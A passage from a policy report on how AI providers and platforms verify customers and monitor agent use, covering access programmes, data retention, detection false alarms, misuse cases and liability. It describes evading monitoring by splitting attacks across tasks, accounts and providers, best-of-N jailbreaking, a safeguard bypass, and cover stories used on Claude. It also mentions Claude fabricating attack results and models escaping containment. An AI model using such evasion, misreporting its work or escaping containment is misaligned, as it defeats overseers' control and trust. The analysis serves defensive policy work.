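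In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A company with a good enough programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

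Cloud companies and others who commented on an earlier outline of the rule reported that the industry had no standard set of questions for new customers, though most companies asked for an email address and a means of payment. Some doubted that the rule would work, because they expected skilled attackers to get past the identity checks.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the executive order on which the rule's parts about AI training and foreign resellers were based.

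The government has since used export controls to reach some of the same customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting access to chips. A data centre can hardly comply without finding out who owns its larger customers, though the rule doesn't impose a general duty to identify customers.

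### What do OpenAI and Anthropic ask for?

The two companies' own checks fall into five schemes. Most concern computer security.

| Scheme | Whom the company checks | Main evidence | What approval opens | Customers of the approved company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation verification | Organisations that build on its models | Business records, a person's photo ID, or both | Certain models, features and programmes | Outside the check |
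| OpenAI's Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber | Security professionals and organisations | Identity, security work and intended use | Fewer refusals and, at the higher tier, specialised cyber models | May not share the access |
| Anthropic's identity verification | Users and organisations that it prompts | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie, and business details for organisations | Certain capabilities | Outside the check |
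| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals and organisations | Identity, security work, security measures and, for higher tiers, proof of expertise | Fewer blocked requests | Can apply themselves on some platforms |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Organisations whose software many people depend on | The harm an attack on them could do, and their security measures | Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software flaws | Benefit indirectly from safer software |

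OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now sets a stricter limit of one account or organisation per person. OpenAI may also ask for a tax number and a description of the intended use, and compare the answers with official records.

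OpenAI launched its security programme as a pilot in February 2026. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is open to individuals and organisations. Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI says they must also have a paid plan and a physical security key. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks on computer systems, and the most capable cyber model requires further approval.

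Project Glasswing chose its members by how much damage an attack on them could do. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. A small group of well-known organisations is much easier to check than the general public, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

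### How would a security-testing firm apply?

Suppose the security-testing firm wants Red Team Access, the middle tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It covers authorised attacks on computer systems.

1. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a selfie.
2. The firm states that it has certain security measures, including background checks and control over its employees' devices.
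3. It shows that it really is a testing firm. A recognised accreditation is enough, and so is public credit for finding a recent software flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
4. If Anthropic approves the application, up to 75 people can use the access, but only for work on the firm's own systems.
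5. To work for clients, the firm applies again. It describes the service and names a company officer who approves it. Its own staff must operate the model, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The third step is therefore mostly verification, while the second is only attestation. Together, the two steps should stop a criminal who invents a firm. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

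None of this evidence shows whether the owner of the next system the firm plans to test has agreed to it. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it, and makes them responsible for staying within the approved scope.

### What does identity leave unknown?

An identity check can establish several useful facts about the firm, but each leaves a related question open.

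| What the company can check | Usual evidence | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The firm exists | An official register | Whether it is honest |
| The applicant is who she claims to be | Photo ID and a selfie | Who will use the account later |
| The staff know how to test systems | Professional certificates | What they will attack |
| The firm has had real clients | A redacted contract or a reference | Whether the next target has consented |

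OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities "in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the identity and use-case questions "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards.

Knowing a customer's identity still makes misuse less attractive, because someone who has shown a passport has more to fear from the police than someone who has given only an email address. It can also help a company recognise a person it has already banned, or notice that several accounts belong to one person. These benefits are smallest against criminals in countries that won't cooperate with the police.

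Anthropic also tries to learn something about applicants' purposes. An October 2026 version of its programme rules lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that somebody will divert the capabilities or that a government will force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Export officials ask similar questions about buyers of advanced chips. The answers may help Anthropic identify a risky type of applicant, but it can't use them to determine whether a particular job is lawful.

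### Who checks a platform's customers?

A model provider knows less about a customer who reaches its model through another company's product. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said that the company might have less direct visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request on third-party platforms, and that it might therefore limit access to its more permissive models there.

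OpenAI relies mainly on forbidding companies with Daybreak access to share it. They may not resell it, build it into a product or let their own customers use it. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

Anthropic lets customers of some platforms apply to it directly. The customer asks the platform for an enrolment link, creates an Anthropic account and goes through the same verification as anyone else. This resembles a payable-through account in banking, where the correspondent bank has to know who uses the account. Customers can get the lower two tiers this way, but not the highest, which covers tests of systems such as power grids.

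A platform can't currently get Anthropic's approval for extra hacking abilities on behalf of all its customers if they write their own instructions. In October Anthropic wasn't reviewing applications for any product that customers used themselves. It has since begun accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Customers of a general agent platform can do both, so each one who wants the extra abilities has to apply individually.

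This arrangement makes the model provider responsible for the check, even though the platform may know the customer better. It makes sense while the programmes are small and platforms have no licence or outside audit to show they can be trusted with it. But a customer who uses several models would have to satisfy several providers, and their decisions may differ. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes being approved by Anthropic immediately and then refused by OpenAI, despite passing the ID check. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't show how often providers reach different decisions.

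### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models without permission to improve their own. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. Knowing that the accounts were connected would have made the scale of the operation much clearer.

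Limiting each person to one verified account would make an operation like this more expensive, since 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 identities. But OpenAI's limit applies only to customers it asks to verify, and most uses of a model don't require verification. Anthropic's figures count only the fraud it found, so, like figures on seized criminal money, they can't show what share was missed.

Resale creates a different problem, because the original customer may be genuine. If the security firm passed every check and then sold its access to strangers, Anthropic would know the firm's name and address but nothing about the people giving the agent instructions. These people are nested customers, like those in correspondent banking. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason for including resellers in its draft cloud rule, saying that foreign resellers might not record who their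 customers were, which left investigators unable to identify them.

OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw access from a customer who breaks the rules on sharing. But to enforce those rules, they have to notice that somebody else is using the account, which an identity check at sign-up can't reveal.

### The June 2026 export directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners.

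Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

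The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It argued that the technique was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It also supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. This is the company's account of its own product, though it said government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

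On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained another safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

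Nationality is much easier to check than purpose, because a passport shows it. But Anthropic would have needed to collect it from everyone in advance. A customer's location wouldn't have helped, because some foreign nationals are in the United States and some Americans are abroad. Anthropic accepts driving licences as photo ID today, but they usually don't show citizenship. Some customers also reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies might have had to check people too.

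The number of users would have made a quick check very difficult. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million of them had tried to prove their nationality and automatic checks had settled 99% of cases, staff would still have had to resolve 2 million. At five minutes each, that would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of work for one full-time employee.

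The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can't add a reliable check to a huge service overnight, but we can learn little from it about checks built in advance. A bank asks for identity documents when a customer opens an account, and an AI company could do the same before giving access to a particular model. The early return of Mythos 5 suggests that governments find small groups of known organisations easier to approve, but it wasn't a test of how accurately anyone could check their employees' nationality.

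Even a perfect nationality check would not have separated safe users from dangerous ones, because it would have excluded an honest security researcher in Germany and admitted an American criminal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* nevertheless advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality, since the government might issue another such order.

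### What do identity checks cost?

An identity check can connect a person's legal name to everything they ask an agent to do. That may matter little to a company testing its own website, but a journalist or political dissident could have good reason to avoid it. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises to use identity documents only to confirm identity and meet safety and legal obligations, and not to train models. It may still have to disclose the documents if it receives a valid legal demand.

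Stored documents are also valuable to thieves, and a victim can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on an outside contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. Anthropic keeps ID images with a specialist company, Persona, instead of on its own systems. This keeps them away from most Anthropic staff, but a specialist that holds documents for many companies is a more attractive target.

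Some honest people can't pass the checks. Both companies reject expired documents, photocopies and digital IDs, so someone whose only valid ID is on their phone has to get another. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region, and its support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. A new security firm with skilled, honest founders could fail because it hasn't been registered for a year and has no past clients. Larger competitors would find the paperwork much easier.

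The checks can also grant access by mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected individuals, apologised and invited them to apply again. As a result, some people with a legitimate need lost access until they could pass a new review.

Companies can reduce all these drawbacks by checking only customers who want access to unusually dangerous abilities, much as sellers under precursor rules question only the buyers of listed chemicals. Requiring a passport from every user would put far more people's documents at risk. It also wouldn't protect the retailer's job applicants, because the retailer has no reason to hide its name.

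## Can upstream companies verify what deployers do?

An identity check covers only the moment a customer signs up, so verifying what the customer does afterwards requires other evidence. Suppose the security-testing firm makes five claims to the platform that hosts its agent: its staff are accredited testers, the agent can't attack any address outside an approved list, the agent probed only 40 computers last week, a client hired the firm to find weaknesses, and the test did no damage. These are attestations, meaning the firm's own statements. To verify them, the platform has to compare them with evidence the firm doesn't control.

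### What evidence would confirm each claim?

| Claim | Evidence that could confirm it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professional standing | Public registers, certificates, references | Registrars, professional bodies, past clients |
| How the agent is configured | Its settings, permissions and approval rules | The platform if it hosts the agent, otherwise the deployer |
| What the agent does | Records of prompts, commands and results | Whoever runs the model and the tools |
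| The purpose behind it | The contract, and the client's own confirmation | The deployer and its client |
| The effects outside | The condition of the client's systems, complaints, losses | The client and anyone else the agent affected |

Configuration is the easiest of these to verify for a platform that hosts the agent, because the platform can read the settings itself. For example, it can confirm that the retailer's agent needs a manager's approval before it rejects an applicant. Approval times are useful too, since a manager who approves 270 rejections in three minutes hasn't read the applications.

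A model provider knows less if the firm runs its own agent software and buys only access to the model. It receives the instructions and list of tools sent with each request, but it can't see which limits the firm's own code enforces or what the agent's passwords unlock. It also can't assume that the tools have their own limits. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, treats authorisation as optional.

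Purpose can change while the settings stay the same, for example when staff start using Schnurr's general office assistant to compare job applicants. Even an honest answer about purpose may be wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

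### Who can see what an agent does?

When an agent uses a tool, the model only writes a request, such as a command to scan a computer. Software on the platform's or the deployer's machines carries out the command and sends the result back to the model as text. The model provider can therefore read the command and the returned text, but has no separate record of what happened to the target.

| Arrangement | Who can see prompts and commands | Who knows the customer | What zero data retention removes |
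|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the model provider | The provider | The provider | The provider's stored copy |
| Access through an agent platform | The platform, and usually the provider | The platform, and sometimes the provider | The provider's copy, though the platform may keep its own |
| Access through a cloud reseller | The reseller, and often not the provider | The reseller | The reseller's stored copy |
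| Open-weight model run by the deployer | The deployer | Nobody upstream | Nothing, since no upstream company has a copy |

When a deployer accesses OpenAI's models directly, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs can include prompts, replies and the results of automated checks. If the agent sends data to another company's tool, that company's policy determines how long it keeps the data.

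Approved business customers can get zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies. Automated filters still check each request as it arrives, but the provider keeps no text to compare with later requests or for an investigator to read. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies, so it relies on their word instead of records. It can withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer and model to investigate a severe risk, but it must first notify the customer in writing, whereas a bank that reports a suspicious customer must keep the report secret.

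The agent platform usually sees the most of what deployers do, because it stores the agent's settings, runs many of its tools and knows which customer gave each instruction. The model provider receives the prompts, but they may all arrive under the platform's single account. Some platforms let customers connect their own provider accounts instead. According to *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models*, a thread on the coding platform Cursor's forum, the customer's own agreement with the provider then governs the data.

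When customers use a model through a cloud reseller, the model provider may not see any of the content. Microsoft states that prompts sent to the OpenAI models it hosts aren't available to OpenAI. Microsoft looks for abuse itself, and its employees may read samples flagged by automated checks. Approved customers can opt out of data storage and human review, though automated checks may continue.

In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, required customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 to let it share their data with the model provider. AWS's *Data retention* now says that AWS keeps the data, does any human review itself and doesn't share the data with the provider. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the company may email a customer with questions about suspicious use and suspend one that doesn't reply, much as a correspondent bank questions the banks it serves.

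These arrangements protect customers' secrets from one more company. But they mean that the model's developer, which probably knows the most about how people misuse the model, doesn't hold the records. Someone can also divide harmful work among several accounts and providers, so no single company sees all of it.

### Models that deployers run themselves

If a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no upstream company sees what the deployer does with it. Open-source agent software, such as the popular OpenClaw released in November 2025, can also run on a user's own machine, but if the user connects it to a hosted model, the model's provider still receives the prompts.

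Genasci Smith and colleagues report that OpenClaw's developers designed it without safety or security guardrails. Chinese authorities soon restricted its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies. Restricting deployers makes sense for software that people can run without any platform operator watching.

A deployer can also use a hosted model to build a system that then runs without it. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but the system kept running because it relies entirely on local models.

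### Fable 5's 30-day retention rule

With the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and replies to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The data is deleted after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires Anthropic to keep it.

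Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Suppose a filter stops 99.5% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 300 versions has a 78% chance of at least one success. If the company notices the pattern and closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to under 10%.

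A company could catch that attack without storing any text, by counting how often the filter blocks each customer. The case for storing text is stronger for espionage or extortion campaigns whose steps look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds another reason: thieves sometimes use a business customer's stolen password, and the company can recognise abnormal behaviour only if it knows what is normal for that customer.

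Many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, found Anthropic's data retention rule hard to accept. Anthropic had expected it to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported. On 19 August OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. About two weeks later Anthropic relaxed its rule, as Willing (2026) describes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

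That headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November, keeps 30-day data retention as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Eligible organisations can use these models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but only until a replacement system is ready. Filters still check these organisations' requests in real time.

Public evidence doesn't yet show how much the rule helps. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report includes only one case involving a Fable or Mythos model, in which somebody used the model's answers to train another model. That may be because the safeguards work well, because criminals prefer cheaper models, or because Anthropic missed other cases.

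### Why are most alarms false?

Records are useful only if someone can find the harmful activity in them. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000,000 deployments, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- The detector flags 95 of the 100 harmful deployments.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999.
- Of the 10,094 flags, only 95 are right, or about 0.9%.

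If the platform closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 105 honest customers for each harmful one. If employees spent two hours investigating each flag instead, they would need about 20,000 hours, which is a year's work for ten people. A large platform could afford to hire them, but they would spend more than 99% of their time reading the records of customers who had done nothing wrong.

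A second, equally accurate check would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 harmful deployments and wrongly confirm about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. About 47% of the remaining flags would be right, but the platform would miss about ten harmful deployments instead of five.

In practice the two checks usually make similar mistakes because they use the same logs. An honest security firm's commands resemble an attack and trigger both detectors, while a criminal's cover story may get past both. A human reviewer who knows that the software has flagged a customer may be inclined to agree. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the honest customers flagged by the first, instead of 1%, about 5,000 false alarms would remain and fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

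A better second check would use a different kind of evidence. The platform could call the security firm's client, using a number from a public register rather than one the firm supplied. Calling takes more work per case, so it is practical only after an automated check has shortened the list.

Focusing on a risky minority of customers helps here too. Suppose 20,000 of the deployments use hacking tools, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The same detector would raise 76 correct alarms and about 199 false ones, so 28% of its alarms would be correct. But it would never check the other 20 harmful deployments, which could easily include a retailer with an unfair ranking tool.

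### What do companies' misuse reports reveal?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

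The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work and at its peak performed several operations per second.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because it had already gone on for so long. Over the next ten days it investigated and banned accounts as it found them. It hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took.

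The records also didn't reliably show how much damage was done, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, describes the campaign's impact as unknown.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several show how far an operation can get first.

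| Who misused Claude | What Anthropic found | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| An extortion group | Attacks using a key stolen from a business customer | The group used the key for about three weeks |
| A political hacker | Attacks on European parties, media and think tanks | The campaign ran for a month on stolen keys |
| A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Tens of thousands of messages within days, including virus research | One customer drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
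| A weapons group in Yemen | Guidance software for rockets, with the work split across sessions | The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |

The stolen keys are a problem for any scheme that relies on professional standing, because a platform could vet a business thoroughly and then, for three weeks, extend the same trust to a thief using that business's keys.

Another case involved several of these weaknesses. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its users' location and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's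 users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

Anthropic didn't claim that the scientists in its biological cases meant any harm. The same research could help people design vaccines or make a virus more dangerous, and even a complete record of the conversations might not show which the scientists intended.

Some users do reveal their purpose. A Russian buyer claimed to want German magnetometers for civilian biomedical work. His individual requests for prices, suppliers and tender documents looked ordinary, but he also used Claude to write briefings for his director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could contradict his stated purpose because he had revealed the real one to Claude. A more careful buyer would have withheld that evidence by writing the briefings himself.

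*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network. So for many of these accounts, Anthropic could see the user preparing for an attack but probably couldn't see the attack itself.

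The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Criminals may have become more ambitious, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose these accounts because the records contained enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't represent everyone Anthropic banned, let alone everyone who misused Claude.

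These reports don't show what share of misuse a company misses. Investigators could help estimate it by starting from the victims. If they traced 50 attacks to Claude and found that Anthropic had already caught 40 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 80%, at least for attacks that victims notice. A company could also hire testers to pose as criminals and count how many it catches.

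### Can a company monitor use without reading it?

Many customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a hospital's, patient records. Thieves can steal stored logs, and courts can demand them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court in *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, even ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data.

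Both companies have responded with systems that scan for patterns without showing the content to their employees. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one called Private Safety Processing.

1. The customer's prompts and replies stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
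2. Software compares related interactions and looks for signs of misuse, or of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.
3. If it finds any, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how severe it is, but doesn't see the content.
4. The customer gets the full alert. It can share the content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal or explain.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system also lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated checks cover a moving window of recent activity, and any warnings go straight to the customer's staff without needing review by an Anthropic employee.

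This may work better than review by Anthropic when the customer is honest. The security firm's manager knows which tests a client has approved, so she can dismiss a false alarm in seconds or notice that a thief is using the firm's account. But if the manager is the criminal, she receives the warning herself. Under its version, OpenAI has grounds to act against such a customer, but it can't check the customer's explanation unless the customer chooses to share the content. Records that a deployer stores itself are also weaker evidence, unless the system prevents the deployer from altering or deleting them.

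The DeepLearning.AI article objects that the AI company's software still has to read the data, wherever it is stored, and that the company decides what counts as unsafe. When the article appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit. These are fair criticisms, but an audit could answer much of the first. Privacy-preserving analysis is a good answer for customers who don't want strangers reading their files, but it does less for anyone who doubts the AI company, or for a company that doubts its customer.

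### Which claims can a company verify?

Upstream companies can verify professional standing fairly well, because registrars and professional bodies hold evidence that an applicant can't easily forge. But the check is only reliable if the account is secure, and it provides little evidence of what the account will be used for next.

A platform that hosts the agent can verify most of the agent's configuration continuously and with little effort. A model provider or cloud reseller can confirm only the parts that appear in the requests it handles. If the deployer runs everything itself, someone would have to inspect its systems, as export officials inspect a delivered server, and the deployer could change the settings after the inspection.

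Upstream companies can verify some of what deployers do. A platform with complete logs could check whether a firm had used its tools to probe only 40 computers, but not whether the firm had probed others by different means. Finding harmful activity that nobody has reported is much harder because searching for it produces false alarms. If a company retains no request data, it can judge each request only as it arrives, unless it has a system that can compare requests in the customer's own storage. Upstream companies can't see activity on open-weight models run elsewhere.

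Upstream companies generally can't verify a deployer's purpose. They can sometimes use logs to prove that a stated purpose is false, as happened with the Russian buyer, but an innocent-looking record doesn't prove that it is true. The best evidence is confirmation from someone with no reason to lie, such as the owner of the systems the security firm wants to test. A platform could ask for that confirmation before a few dangerous jobs, but it would be impractical to ask before every task.

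Effects are the hardest to verify, because the people who have the evidence may never have heard of the platform. Anthropic learned of the rocket test's apparent failure in Yemen because the group came back within hours to ask Claude why it had failed. Usually nobody reports the outcome, and some of the people affected, such as the retailer's rejected applicants, may not know that an agent was involved.

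## How could the obligations be divided?

Model providers, agent platforms and deployers can each verify different things, so giving them all the same duties would make little sense. Proposals for dividing those duties are based on three different reasons for holding a company responsible: it chose how the AI is used, it built the capability, or it controls a particular precaution.

### Choice, capability or control?

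In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that the law should concentrate on whoever uses AI to do harm. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. No single law regulates how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. The best reason to treat agents the same way is that only the deployer knows an agent's purpose and can decide not to pursue it. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* adds that existing law can cover harmful uses, and that audits and impact assessments burden start-ups more than their richer competitors.

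The White House took a similar view in March 2026. It wanted to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

Neither a16z nor the White House would free developers from every duty. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* also asks for a national standard on model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber risks. Under the White House plan, states could still enforce general consumer protection and fraud laws against developers, though Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible liability shield to the one that protects gun manufacturers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* points out that the plan does not specify when a duty to design a product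 safely becomes liability for what somebody else does with it. For example, a platform that sets no spending limit has made a poor design choice, even if a thief does the spending.

This view is weakest on harm that no deployer chose, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The law professor Gabriel Weil would instead use liability to make developers account for the risks they impose on others, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* describes. Paul Ohm and Representative Lori Trahan favour strict liability for similar reasons. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, according to Latham & Watkins. The developer decides whether to release a model, earns money from its use, can fix a fault for all customers at once and can usually afford to pay damages.

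IMDA's working group discussed an arrangement in which one company, chosen by law for its wealth or closeness to the harm, pays the victim first and then recovers money from the others. Some members worried that users would become careless if someone else always paid. A provider that had to pay for harm from uses it couldn't see would also have good reason to refuse honest customers.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. This approach never requires a company to do something it can't, and it lets the law require several precautions at once. However, each company can claim that the failure happened in another company's part of the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the "many hands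 problem" and argue that making providers disclose information doesn't solve it.

Precautions are best assigned to the companies with the control and knowledge to take them, because a duty that a company can't perform prevents nothing. Decisions about who compensates a victim should also consider ability to pay, because the company at fault may have no money.

### Where published frameworks disagree

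The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose founding sponsors include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its main rule is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party". Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make a company's chatbot reveal customers' personal data. The model provider is accountable for how well the model resists the attack, the cloud platform for keeping its customers' systems separate, and the application developer for limiting what the chatbot can access. The company using the chatbot is accountable for having classified the data properly.

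The rule that exactly one party is accountable becomes harder to apply as agents gain autonomy. CoSAI makes the user accountable when a person starts each action, and the application developer when a person approves or supervises the agent's work. For agents that run mostly unsupervised, the developer and the agent platform share accountability. A retailer that builds its own hiring agent on a platform is both user and application developer, so it would be accountable for most of what the agent does, which is convenient for companies that sell models and platforms.

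Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), tools and an environment. It does not assign any of them to a particular party, and says security depends on choices by every party. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, nevertheless presents the harness, tools and environment as the deployer's responsibility. Pik co-founded Backslash, which sells security products for those three. A deployer on a hosted platform may be unable to change much of the harness or the tools.

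Anthropic, which sells both models and finished agents, argued in a filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the harness and environment, not the model, determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong (Anthropic, 2026). The PocketOS case supports this, since a more restricted token would have saved the database. But OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them, so a capable model can sometimes defeat the other precautions.

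The academics Zhang and Xu consider agents that operate a person's account on a site such as Amazon. They suggest that the agent's provider should be responsible if the agent exceeds its authority or keeps acting after the account holder withdraws permission, and that the account holder should be responsible mainly for deliberate wrongs, such as giving fraudulent instructions.

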